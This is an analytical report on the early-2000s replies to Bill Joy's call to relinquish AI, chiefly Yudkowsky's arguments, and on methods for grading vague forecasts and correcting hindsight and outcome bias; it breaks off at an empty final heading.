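# How to judge the 2000s forecasts that AI development could not be given up

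## The proposal to give up AI and the replies it received, 2000 to 2008

Between 2000 and 2008, several technologists and early writers on AI safety argued that humanity could not give up developing artificial intelligence and that trying to would do harm. They were responding, directly or indirectly, to Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, called for *relinquishment*, which means deciding not to develop a technology at all. This goes further than a pause or moratorium, which ends after a fixed time or once stated conditions are met.

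This report uses "the dismissals" as a neutral label for the texts that argued against giving up AI. Some of the writers thought a halt would be wrong as well as impossible, and one thought that even campaigning for it was dangerous.

### Joy's proposal

Joy said his unease began in the autumn of 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil argue that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but he changed his mind because of progress in computer hardware. Until 1999 he had expected Moore's law, the exponential growth in the power of computer chips, to reach physical limits around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics then convinced him that the growth could last another thirty years. He estimated that by 2030 industry could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and that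 an intelligent robot might be possible by then.

He worried about three fields: genetics, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He gave two reasons for thinking them worse than nuclear weapons. Their products can copy themselves, so one small accident or crime can grow without limit. They also require only knowledge, not rare materials or large facilities, which puts mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals. He added that companies drawn by large profits, not military laboratories, were doing most of the work.

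Joy considered two alternatives before proposing relinquishment. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the colonists might take the danger with them. He thought defensive shields, such as a nanotechnological "immune system" for the biosphere, would be at least as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop. The only realistic course left, he wrote, was to hold back the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He did not say which research in robotics or AI should end. In his view, people would have to agree, as a species, on what they wanted before they could tell what to give up.

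Joy cited biological weapons as a precedent. The United States had stopped developing them unilaterally and without preconditions, reasoning that they are hard to invent but easy to copy. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 followed. Joy found the nuclear record much less encouraging. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic weapons work under international control, failed, and the US Senate had just rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests.

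Joy called verification difficult but not unsolvable. He acknowledged that military and commercial uses of the three fields are hard to separate, so inspectors would need a regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as buildings. This would take away some of companies' secrecy and citizens' privacy. Scientists would also have to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and have the courage to report colleagues who broke it. Joy thought there was still time to change course, but that the last chance was approaching quickly.

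### Kurzweil, More and Dertouzos

In May 2000, the philosopher Max More wrote one of the early replies, the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. The institute promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. More argued that relinquishment could not work and was unethical.

On practical grounds, More argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised them medical, material and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. He therefore called a voluntary global agreement a "utopian fantasy" and said coercion would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". He put the chances of achieving global relinquishment at "practically zero". He thought partial relinquishment was worse than none, since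 it would disarm responsible developers and leave the field to people full of hatred and ambition. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster instead, along with defences against them.

More's ethical objection differs in kind, and no later event could confirm or refute it. He objected that relinquishment would leave sick and dying people without treatment, and he considered mere survival an inadequate goal. Even if giving up these technologies improved humanity's odds, he wrote, it would not necessarily be the most ethical choice. He wrote only briefly about AI, saying that the prospect of it seemed to recede with every step forward. But he thought nobody could realistically prevent it, and that people would do best to absorb machine intelligence into themselves.

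Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, conceded far more to Joy. He shared the concern about self-replicating technology, had helped bring it to Joy's attention, and often defended Joy against critics who thought the scenario far-fetched. They disagreed about how broadly to give up technology, which Kurzweil called the granularity of relinquishment. He thought giving up all technology, as the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski had demanded, was neither desirable nor feasible. Giving up a whole field was also untenable in his view. Many separate efforts at miniaturisation were converging on nanotechnology, for example, so no one could cancel it as a single project. He argued that any person, company or nation that gave up the work would commit "economic suicide", and that the work would continue underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise.

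Kurzweil accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant giving up particular dangerous designs while the rest of the field carried on. His main example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that engineers should not build devices able to replicate in a natural environment. Another example was a ban on replicators that carry their own copying instructions, so that each would have to fetch them from a secure central server. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, police surveillance and defensive technology. He was somewhat reassured by the limited harm from computer viruses, which he estimated did damage worth less than 0.1% of the benefit of the networks they infected. All his examples of fine-grained relinquishment concern nanotechnology, and he named no line of AI research that developers ought to give up.

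Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, kept the same position but used stronger language. One heading in his chapter on the dangers is "Totalitarian Relinquishment", and he called broad relinquishment ethically unjustified because technology could relieve disease and poverty. Yet in the same chapter he wrote approvingly of a moratorium in which biologists had suspended gene-splicing experiments for ten months while they worked out safety rules. He reported that the field had followed the rules strictly and had no reported accidents in the thirty years since. He did not apply this example to AI. He saw no absolute protection against "strong" AI, meaning machines that match or exceed human intelligence. He thought the best hope was an open market in which customers accept or reject each small advance, so that as the technology merges with human life "it will reflect our values because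 it will be us".

Michael Dertouzos, who directed the Laboratory for Computer Science at MIT, said that we cannot tell whether an invention was good even in hindsight. If he was right, Joy was asking people to make a judgement in advance that they cannot make afterwards. The same doubt applies to the optimists, who were as sure as Joy about whether the benefits would outweigh the harms.

### Yudkowsky's argument of 2001

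*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) made the fullest case against giving up AI in particular. Yudkowsky wrote it for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By "Friendly AI" he meant a system that makes real plans in the world, may improve itself far beyond human ability, and still acts for people's benefit. The institute had started its own project to build one, and was also developing the theory and trying to persuade other AI projects to adopt it. The institute hoped that a Friendly AI would arrive before other dangerous technologies and help humanity handle them.

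Yudkowsky was an interested party, since relinquishment would have ended that project, and he was open about it. His chapter on policy closes by recommending support for Friendly AI, through the institute or independently. In the chapter's headings, he marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and what he called selective support with a plus sign.

Yudkowsky first defined what relinquishment would have to achieve. Opponents of cloning or genetically modified food succeed if they keep the technology rare. He called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic", and for these the goal was that no party should ever develop them, even once. This is stricter than Joy's wording, which was about limiting development. Yudkowsky wrote that he could see no possible way to achieve the stricter goal.

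Yudkowsky's first objection was political. Joy kept writing that "we" must relinquish these technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. He argued that a humanity united enough to refuse AI could more easily end world hunger or turn every nation into a liberal democracy. The most he could imagine was an official policy against AI in the United States and most other countries. He suggested that anyone who also wanted to stop the growth of computing power should first get the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons as a trial run, since those have few or no civilian uses.

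Yudkowsky then asked what would happen under such an incomplete ban. Computing power would keep growing, and the more of it builders have, the less insight they need. He pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a line that starts far above anyone's ability and sinks as computers improve, until it reaches the best research project in the world. If nobody builds AI then, the line keeps sinking. AI comes within reach of countries that ignore the ban, then of factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement", and eventually it might arise by accident. The intelligence needed to make an AI *Friendly* does not fall in the same way, because he considered that a problem of design and understanding, which raw computing power does not solve. Delay therefore widens the gap between the intelligence needed to build any AI and that needed to build a safe one. He concluded that Friendly AI should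 come soon after AI first became computationally feasible.

Yudkowsky also thought a ban would change who led AI development. Without one, the most advanced projects would attract the cleverest researchers, who were also the most likely to grasp the safety problem. If the research were outlawed or made disreputable, the leading project at any given time would more probably belong to a rogue state or a fringe group that cared less about safety. Relinquishment might delay AI by a few years, and he allowed that this could make sense, but only for someone who thought the delay was worth letting a non-compliant state or faction develop it first.

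Yudkowsky also claimed that calling for relinquishment does damage even when it fails. A campaign that taught the public to see AI as evil would also taint Friendly AI. It would spread an "us against them" picture of machines with human lusts for power, which he considered the chief obstacle to understanding the real problem. If the campaigners gained enough influence to start banning things, open academic discussion of safety would collapse and projects would disappear from public view. He granted that public hostility might slow careless projects more than careful ones. He also granted that a well-informed movement could in theory avoid most of the harm, but he thought such a movement was "spectacularly unlikely" to exist.

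Part of his argument rests on a theory about the advocates' psychology. He wrote that people who hear of a threat run from it, even when a small change of course would be safer. In his example, one plan has a 95 per cent chance of leading to a 90 per cent risk of extinction and a supposed 5 per cent chance of escaping all risk, while another plan has a 20 per cent risk of extinction. The first plan's total risk is about 85 per cent, which is far worse, yet it can feel better because it offers some hope of perfect safety. The arithmetic is correct, but it supports his conclusion only if relinquishment resembles the first plan and building Friendly AI resembles the second, which the example does not show.

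Yudkowsky was nearly as critical of regulation. He expected legislators to enforce whatever rules sounded plausible, and in his experience these were always "unbreakable" restraints like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He thought writing a correct theory into law would work little better, because a court cannot check whether programmers have understood it. He compared such a law to one requiring modular code, since programmers who don't understand the idea will write code that only looks modular.

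That left selective support, which means picking the technology you prefer and speeding it up. Its advantage over both kinds of restriction was that each additional researcher or donor helps at once, whereas a ban does nothing until its supporters control a government. This last step of the argument is about what a small group can usefully do, so it could hold even if governments were more capable of stopping AI than he believed.

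### The version of 2008

Yudkowsky returned to the question in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic. He now sorted all plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate.

| Strategy | Who has to act | His judgement | Where it applies to technology |
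|---|---|---|---|
| Local | One group with enough will, talent and money for a specific task | Ordinarily the most plausible | Speeding up a desirable technology |
| Majoritarian | Most members of a large existing body, such as a legislature, an electorate or the United Nations | Sometimes workable, given decades | Slowing down a dangerous technology |
| Unanimous | Everyone, because a single defector or small group can bring on catastrophe | Unworkable | Halting or relinquishing a technology |

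Yudkowsky argued that the kind of strategy needed depends on what AI turns out to be able to do. If no single AI can cause a global catastrophe, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from the rest, then ordinary politics may suffice. Laws could require researchers to publish their safety strategies or punish those whose systems do harm. He thought another case was more likely, in which the first AI to pass some threshold of ability can either wipe out humanity or prevent any hostile successor. Then one team has to succeed once, on the first attempt, at a local task of extreme technical difficulty. In the worst case, a single AI can destroy humanity and no AI can stop people from building more. Everyone would then have to refrain forever, a prospect he compared to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. He wrote that people cannot choose which case holds, any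 more than they can choose the speed of light.

Yudkowsky gave relinquishment a single sentence, saying that halting a technology "tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy". He did not argue at that point for why slowing AI needs only a majority while halting it needs everybody. His nearest argument is in his discussion of hardware in Bostrom and Cirkovic. Nuclear controls work by guarding plutonium and enriched uranium, he noted, but the raw material of AI is the computer, and computers were already in wristwatches and dishwashers. The only remaining barrier to the danger was missing knowledge. Joy had made almost the same observation in 2000, when he wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining and that anyone can copy them. He took this as a reason to stop before the knowledge existed, while Yudkowsky took it as a reason to think that stopping would fail.

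Even so, his tone had softened by 2008. In 2001 he had called relinquishment "implausible to the point of impossibility" and spent pages on the motives of its supporters. In his 2008 passages on strategy, he did not diagnose anyone's motives or claim that advocacy does harm. He now treated slowing a technology down as a respectable but exhausting project. He wrote that history records some successes, but that a person should not start without being ready to give a whole life to it, and that one life would not be enough.

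He was also milder about rules for hardware. He would not argue for limits on supercomputers, and he would not rely on them to keep AI from ever being developed, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". But he would make no great effort to fight them, since he did not expect the builders of a Friendly AI to need such machines. His view of computing power itself had changed more. In 2001 he had argued against slowing progress in computation relative to other technologies. By 2008 he considered any technology that increases available computing power a net negative, because it makes AI easier to build and does nothing for safety. He still thought a complete halt was impossible.

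It is easy to use later events to argue either that the dismissals were right or that they were wrong. No general halt to AI development has happened since these texts appeared, but calls for one became prominent from 2023, and Yudkowsky himself, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), has joined them.

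## Turning a dismissal into claims that can be graded

Nobody can grade the claim "relinquishing AI is impossible" as it stands, because it gives no date on which to check it, no probability and no definition of success. Success could mean a ten-year halt, a treaty among the great powers, or a world in which nobody ever builds AI, and the last might be impossible even if a ten-year halt was achievable.

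Yudkowsky's 2001 text is better than the bare slogan in one respect, because it defines success as no party ever developing the technology, even once. By that definition, a single project that develops AI anywhere would confirm the forecast that relinquishment will fail, but no number of years without AI could prove the forecast false, since someone might still build it later. To grade the forecast, one has to add a deadline that Yudkowsky did not supply.

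### Forecasts, feasibility judgements and recommendations

The word "impossible" also conflates three kinds of claim. A *forecast* is about what will happen, a *feasibility judgement* is about what people could achieve if they seriously tried, and a *recommendation* is about what they ought to do. *Creating Friendly AI* contains all three within a few pages. Yudkowsky's claim that under an incomplete ban "Moore's Law would keep ticking" is a forecast, his statement that he saw no possible means of achieving relinquishment is a feasibility judgement, and his call for selective support for Friendly AI is a recommendation.

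In principle, we can test a forecast by waiting until its date and checking what happened, but that is not enough to test a judgement about feasibility. If a town has never voted on building a bridge, the lack of a bridge doesn't show that the town couldn't afford one. The direct test is a serious attempt. Where nobody has made one, the evidence has to come from similar attempts elsewhere and from what is known about the obstacles. Theories of feasibility disagree about how much such evidence can prove.

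Judging a recommendation requires comparing the options as they looked at the time, and it also depends on values. Whether a forecast behind the recommendation comes true doesn't determine whether it was good advice. Max More's objection that relinquishment would leave sick people without treatment should be judged the same way, and no event could settle it.

Readers who don't separate the three claims will treat evidence for one as evidence for the others. No general halt to AI development has happened since 2001, which supports the forecast that none would happen. This doesn't show that a halt was infeasible, let alone that campaigning for one was a mistake.

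### Putting numbers on vague words

In 1951 Sherman Kent, of the CIA's Board of National Estimates, discovered that people could read very different odds into the same forecast. The board had written that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds this meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour. The official was taken aback, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from 20 per cent to 80 per cent.

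Kent's remedy was a chart that tied five phrases to ranges of probability. "Almost certain" meant 93 per cent, give or take 6, and "almost certainly not" meant 7 per cent, give or take 5. Impossibility was a separate category, at exactly zero. He wanted analysts to use "possible" only for things whose odds nobody could estimate, and never with an adjective. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that he was giving language a false precision. According to Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts*, the CIA did not adopt the proposal, although the intelligence agencies later replaced vague words with numbers.

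The psychologist Philip Tetlock asks for more than a fixed vocabulary. In the tournaments he runs, forecasters have to attach explicit probabilities to well-defined outcomes within a well-defined time. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, remarked that well-known pundits avoid all three and so appear to take a risk without taking one. By this standard, none of the dismissals is a proper forecast.

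Many other long-range forecasts are also hard to grade. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead to learn how accurate they tend to be, and concluded that most were too vague to teach him much. For example, one forecast from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but nobody can say what would count as such a machine. He accepted that a vague forecast can still be graded if every reasonable reading of it gives the same answer. "There will be no worldwide halt to AI development by 2026" meets that condition.

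Muehlhauser also warned that a correct forecast deserves little credit if it was easy, and that old forecasts rarely come with a baseline showing how easy they were. The dismissals predicted that there would be no worldwide halt, but a person in 2001 who had never thought about AI could have predicted the same by assuming that things would go on as before. Yudkowsky's reasons therefore have to be graded separately from the prediction.

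### The inferred probability method

In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) developed a way to score forecasts as written. They first list the events that a document forecasts, keeping close to its wording. Several readers then study the document and record the probability they think it conveys for each event, not the one they believe themselves, and the researchers average the answers. Other people, who see neither the document nor the probabilities, find out whether each event happened. The researchers can then score the forecasts like any others.

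The team tried this on 237 forecast events from 14 documents about international politics: nine from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's and two declassified US National Intelligence Estimates. Six employees of the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation, served as readers, and three of them read everything. Those three agreed fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.70 (1 would be perfect agreement), although one reader's average estimate was 71 per cent and another's was 62 per cent. When two outcome checkers both gave a definite answer, they agreed 79 per cent of the time. The team could settle 187 of the 237 events. It could not settle, for example, whether Turkey had "eliminated" a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. The readers put that forecast at 70, 50 and 30 per cent, and one checker later said it had happened while the other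 said it had not.

The documents did badly at separating events that happened, which had an average inferred probability of 0.74, from events that did not, which had an average of 0.52. Lehner and colleagues blamed this largely on the writers leaving out the obvious and describing mainly what they thought likely. The documents did much better on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. Of the 51 events that readers placed at about 90 per cent, 41 (80 per cent) occurred. The average gap over all levels was 11 percentage points, compared with roughly 15 for political experts who had given Tetlock explicit numbers.

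Ideally the readers would not know how things turned out, but they read eleven of the documents years after the events. They read three Stratfor forecasts at the start of the forecast period. If knowing the outcome had biased the readings, the eleven older documents should have looked more accurate than the three new ones, but they didn't. Calibration was about the same, and the new forecasts did better at separating what happened from what didn't. The two groups contained different documents, and the team did not claim that the result holds in general. It advised future researchers to include some readers who know nothing about the subject. The risk of bias is greater for the dismissals, because almost anyone who reads them today knows that no halt followed, and many know that Yudkowsky later changed sides.

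David Mandel, a researcher at Canada's defence department, doubted that readers can put their own opinions aside at all. He examined a later study in which Lehner and Bradley Stastny used the method to compare intelligence reports with a prediction market. The five readers stated their own forecasts just before inferring the reports' forecasts. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, Mandel (2019) found a correlation of 0.52 between the two sets of forecasts.

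Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, answered that the inferred numbers and the readers' own opinions concern the same events, so they would correlate even if the readers were unbiased. A person's inferred numbers correlated at 0.43 with their own opinions and at 0.26 with other people's opinions, and the second correlation cannot be due to bias. Subtracting the square of the second correlation from the square of the first leaves about 12 per cent of the variation in the inferred numbers that bias could explain.

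Lehner and Stastny's second point matters more for old essays. An author who writes "fair chance" may have had no number in mind, so Lehner and Stastny score a report as its readers understand it. The grade therefore applies to the text and its readers' interpretation together. Mandel's criticism assumes that a report contains a true probability, which readers may get wrong.

Language models are a poor choice of reader for a well-known forecast whose outcome they have already learned, even though using them would save money. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) cite earlier work in which models gave the same expression a higher probability when they took the attached statement to be true, an effect much larger than in humans. Their own tests of 19 models on eleven expressions found that the models rank the words as people do but assign higher numbers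 to most of them, including "unlikely" and "improbable".

### The 2001 argument as five claims

Summing up his reasons, Yudkowsky called relinquishment "implausible to the point of impossibility". On Kent's chart, "impossibility" is zero and "almost certainly not" covers roughly 2 to 12 per cent. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled human ratings from earlier studies in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, and "impossible" is also zero there. Yudkowsky's phrase stops just short of that word, so taken alone it could mean anything from zero to Kent's "almost certainly not". The surrounding text suggests a lower number, because Yudkowsky also wrote that he simply did not believe relinquishment was possible and that it presupposed a capability humanity did not have. A fair reading is a 0 to 5 per cent chance of success, a range estimated from the wording rather than by a panel.

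The width of the range matters because nobody has a reason to try if the chance of success is zero, but at 5 per cent a person who thinks extinction is at stake might well try, provided the attempt does no great harm if it fails. Yudkowsky's case against trying therefore needed more than the phrase, and he meant the rest of his argument to supply it. That argument can be divided into five claims.

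| Claim | Kind | Conditional? | Confidence suggested by the wording | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No sufficient coalition can form | Feasibility judgement | No | 95–100% | An enforced agreement among all parties able to build AI; more weakly, past bans that held among all capable parties despite military or commercial temptation |
| 2. Growing computing power will bring AI within reach of small groups | Forecast | Yes, on computers continuing to improve | 75–95% | Small groups falling further behind the leading projects while computers keep improving |
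| 3. A partial ban favours the careless | Forecast of an effect | Yes, on a ban or on AI research becoming disreputable | A careless project at least twice as likely to lead as without a ban | A partial ban under which careful projects keep the lead |
| 4. Advocacy for relinquishment harms safety work | Forecast of an effect | Yes, on a campaign taking place | 70–95% | Safety research and open discussion growing because of a campaign |
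| 5. Accelerating a preferred technology is the better course | Recommendation | No | No probability applies | Reasons, available at the time, to think that such support also speeds up the dangerous versions, or that slowing them down was practicable |

The ranges are rough because his confidence varied from sentence to sentence. On claim 2, he thought it safe to assume that computing power would grow. He was less definite about the consequences, writing that "any good hacker" *may* be able to build an AI one day and that its accidental creation may become possible. Kent would have refused to put odds on a bare "may", so the range in the table covers small groups and leaves accidents out. On claim 4, he wrote that campaigners would "probably" interfere with safety work, but his closing recommendations say that their efforts *will* have net negative effects.

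Claim 3 is a comparison, so it has no single probability. Yudkowsky's phrase was "far more likely". If the chance of a careless leader was 10 per cent without a ban, he might have meant that it would be 30 or 60 per cent with one. A grader would need to know who led with a ban and who would have led without one.

The inferred probability method also doesn't cover conditional claims, which Lehner and colleagues left out. If the condition is never met, there is no outcome to compare with the inferred probability. No large group of countries has outlawed AI research, so the part of claim 3 about bans is an *untested conditional*, a claim about what would follow from something nobody has tried. The condition of claim 4 has been met, because people have campaigned publicly for a halt since 2023, but it is still hard to find out how much safety research there would have been without those campaigns.

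Claim 1 is also harder to grade because the forecast may have affected the outcome. MITRE lists this among the objections to scoring intelligence forecasts, since a prediction can lead people to act and prevent the event. The dismissals could have had the opposite effect and helped bring about what they predicted. People who dismissed a halt told readers who were worried about AI that it was hopeless. If any of those readers gave up for that reason, the lack of a coalition is partly a result of the forecast, and is weaker evidence that the forecast was well founded. We don't know how many did, and the audience in 2001 was probably too small for this to matter much.

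### A forecast that did come due

One remark in the 2001 text is an unconditional forecast. Yudkowsky thought it "spectacularly unlikely" that there would be a well-informed advocacy group, one that understood anthropomorphism (the habit of ascribing human psychology to machines) and stressed only realistic dangers. He gave no deadline, but a single example at any date would prove him wrong. No standard chart of probability terms includes "spectacularly unlikely". Kent took "unlikely" to mean a chance of about 25 per cent, and "spectacularly" makes it much stronger, so 5 per cent or less seems a fair reading.

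Yudkowsky had expected campaigners to warn about machines with human lusts for power. The best candidate for a counterexample is the campaign he later joined. *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a hostile review from Mindplex, summarizes the core thesis of his 2025 book as the claim that superintelligent AIs would develop "weird, strange, alien preferences" and pursue them until humanity is extinct. That is nearly the opposite of the warning he had expected. One book doesn't show what a group of campaigners argues, so grading the forecast depends on counting the campaigners who share the book's argument.

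Two words in the forecast, "realistic" and "antitechnology", are open to dispute. Critics of the campaign deny that the dangers it warns of are realistic, but in 2001 Yudkowsky contrasted realistic dangers with those that would be likely only if AIs had humanlike minds, and the book's dangers count as realistic by that standard. People who oppose one technology may reject the label "antitechnology", but Yudkowsky was discussing groups that turn the public against AI, and he was concerned about their effect on work to make it safe. The forecast failed on the reading that matters to his argument.

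A few pages later he set a stricter test. To avoid the harm, a group would have to demonise AI researchers rather than AIs, and demonise careless projects slightly more than careful ones. He wrote that hoping for a group with that much knowledge and maturity "verges on fantasy". It is much harder to say whether today's campaigners meet this description.

One miss doesn't prove that 5 per cent was an unreasonable estimate, because unlikely things happen. But the miss affects claim 4. Yudkowsky had conceded that the damage from a well-informed group would be mostly limited to shifts in funding. Once such a group exists, his main reason for expecting advocacy to do harm no longer applies to all advocates.

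### Whether splitting distorts the argument

A defender of the dismissals could object that Yudkowsky's claims support one another, so a grader who takes them one at a time may fail him on a claim his conclusion didn't need, or pass him on every claim and miss that the conclusion doesn't follow. Splitting an argument can also make a confident author look overconfident, because five independent claims that are each 90 per cent likely have only a 59 per cent chance of all being true. On the other hand, Petridis and colleagues mention a long-known finding that people judge an event more probable once someone has unpacked it into its parts.

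The dismissal should therefore be split carefully. Readers should have the whole passage in front of them when they assign a number, as Lehner's readers did, and the grader should record which claims depend on which. The 59 per cent applies only to an argument that needs all its parts, and this one does not. Claim 5 could be true even if claim 1 is false. If governments could stop AI, a small group with little influence over them might still do more good by supporting safer research. But claim 3 matters much less if claim 1 is false, because a coalition of everyone able to build AI would leave no careless outsiders to benefit.

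Leaving the argument whole also has a drawback, because readers tend to grade its most memorable part, in this case the word "impossible", and apply that grade to the rest.

The grades also apply to texts rather than people. Yudkowsky's views, for example, kept changing. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he describes looking back in late 2002, about a year and a half after *Creating Friendly AI*, at the AI proposals of "Eliezer1997", his name for his earlier self. Years later, in John Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said he did not see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI "for very long" in a world already full of computers. This claim differs from the one he made in 2001. A law that delayed AI by ten years might refute it, depending on what "very long" means, but would not refute the 2001 claim,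 which defined success as nobody ever building AI. Mindplex's reviewer calls his later support for a halt a "U-turn". That support shows that he no longer accepts the old conclusion, but he could have dropped it because the reasoning was always faulty or because the world had changed.

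## Hindsight bias, outcome bias and what reduces them

Knowing what happened after 2008 can distort a reader's judgement of the dismissals in two ways. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more likely or easier to foresee than it seemed beforehand. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

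Suppose a ferry captain sails when forecasters give a 10 per cent chance of a storm, and a storm sinks the ferry. An inspector who concludes that the storm was obviously coming shows hindsight bias. Another inspector shows outcome bias if he accepts the 10 per cent figure but calls the decision bad only because the ferry sank.

Using later knowledge is sometimes appropriate. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe a doctor who finds nothing on an X-ray and a second doctor who sees a large tumour on a later one. The second doctor should use the later image to treat the patient, but should not testify that the first doctor ought to have seen the tumour. Similarly, events since 2008 may give people good reasons to support or oppose a halt now without showing that anyone reasoned badly in 2001.

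### Fischhoff's experiments

Research on hindsight bias began with Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. The passage mentioned advantages on both sides. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely and the mountains suited their raiding tactics. The British commanders were used to the plains, and their officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats.

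One group of students read only this passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the war had ended, with a different ending for each group. The true ending was a British victory. All the students then estimated how probable each of the four endings had been, given the passage. The table gives the averages for the English-speaking students, with 20 in each group.

| Ending | Estimate by students given no ending | Estimate by students told that this ending had happened |
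|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also ran the experiment with Hebrew-speaking students, and with passages about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy patients. In all 24 comparisons across these experiments, students gave an outcome a higher average probability if they believed it had happened. The rise ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. Hearing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

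The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. Among the Hebrew speakers, those told of a British victory gave an average of 5.78 to the fact that British officers had learned caution from their defeats. Those told of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.11, and those told nothing gave it 4.28. Knowing the outcome changed which facts seemed important. A reader of *Creating Friendly AI* today may likewise pick out its remarks on computing power and pass over others that seemed just as important in 2001.

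These shifts alone don't prove that the students made a mistake. Someone who learns that the British won may reasonably infer that they were stronger than the passage suggested, and Fischhoff acknowledged that nobody can prove an estimate for a unique event wrong unless it treated something that didn't happen as certain. He therefore ran a second experiment, in which 80 students read an ending and were asked to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points higher, on average, than those of students who hadn't known it. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere had answered without knowing the outcome. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. Neither figure differed significantly from the 10.8 points in the first experiment, so the instruction to set the outcome aside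 had done little or nothing.

The Gurkha story, which later writers often retell, gave a weak result in the second experiment. Students who tried to ignore a British victory put its probability at 29.8 per cent, almost the same as the 29.4 per cent from students who had never heard of it. For two of the other endings, the estimates fell slightly. Fischhoff could find no reason for this except chance in the choice of students. These results mean that nobody can correct a modern reader's estimate of the odds in 2001 by subtracting ten points.

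### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Psychologists now divide hindsight bias into three components, which can occur separately. *Memory distortion* is misremembering one's earlier forecast as closer to what happened than it was. *Inevitability* is the belief that the event had to happen, and *foreseeability* is the belief that one could have predicted it.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated memory distortion in a study of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the visits, students estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the visits, the students tried to recall their estimates. They remembered them as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

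Most people who grade the dismissals made no forecast about a halt to AI in 2001, so they have none to misremember, but the other two components of hindsight bias can still affect their judgement. Memory distortion may affect the people who wrote the dismissals when they describe what they used to think, but their accounts can be checked against the published texts.

Inevitability mainly affects the grade for Yudkowsky's first claim, that no sufficient coalition could form, because a reader who knows that none formed may feel that none ever could have. Roese and Vohs attribute this feeling to the stories people construct about causes, with better stories producing a stronger bias. Writers can easily explain why no halt happened by pointing to commercial profit and rivalry between states. But if governments had signed a treaty in 2015, writers could easily have explained that by the fear of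 catastrophe.

Foreseeability affects how much blame the author gets, and it doesn't always rise with inevitability. *Hindsight Bias* (Blank, Musch and Pohl, 2007) lists a study of Leipzig's candidacy for the Olympic Games in which people saw the result as both inevitable and unforeseeable. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) describes an experiment in which people who had lost imaginary money on a risky share rated the loss as less foreseeable afterwards than before.

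Roese and Vohs suggest that how people look back on a bad result depends on who was in control. People who could be blamed for it tend to say they couldn't have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the Israeli election of 1999, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did. An author who has abandoned an argument therefore has a motive to say that nobody could have known better, and his critics may be too ready to say that the mistake was obvious at the time. Neither claim is strong evidence of what people could have known in 2001.

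### Whether the findings hold up

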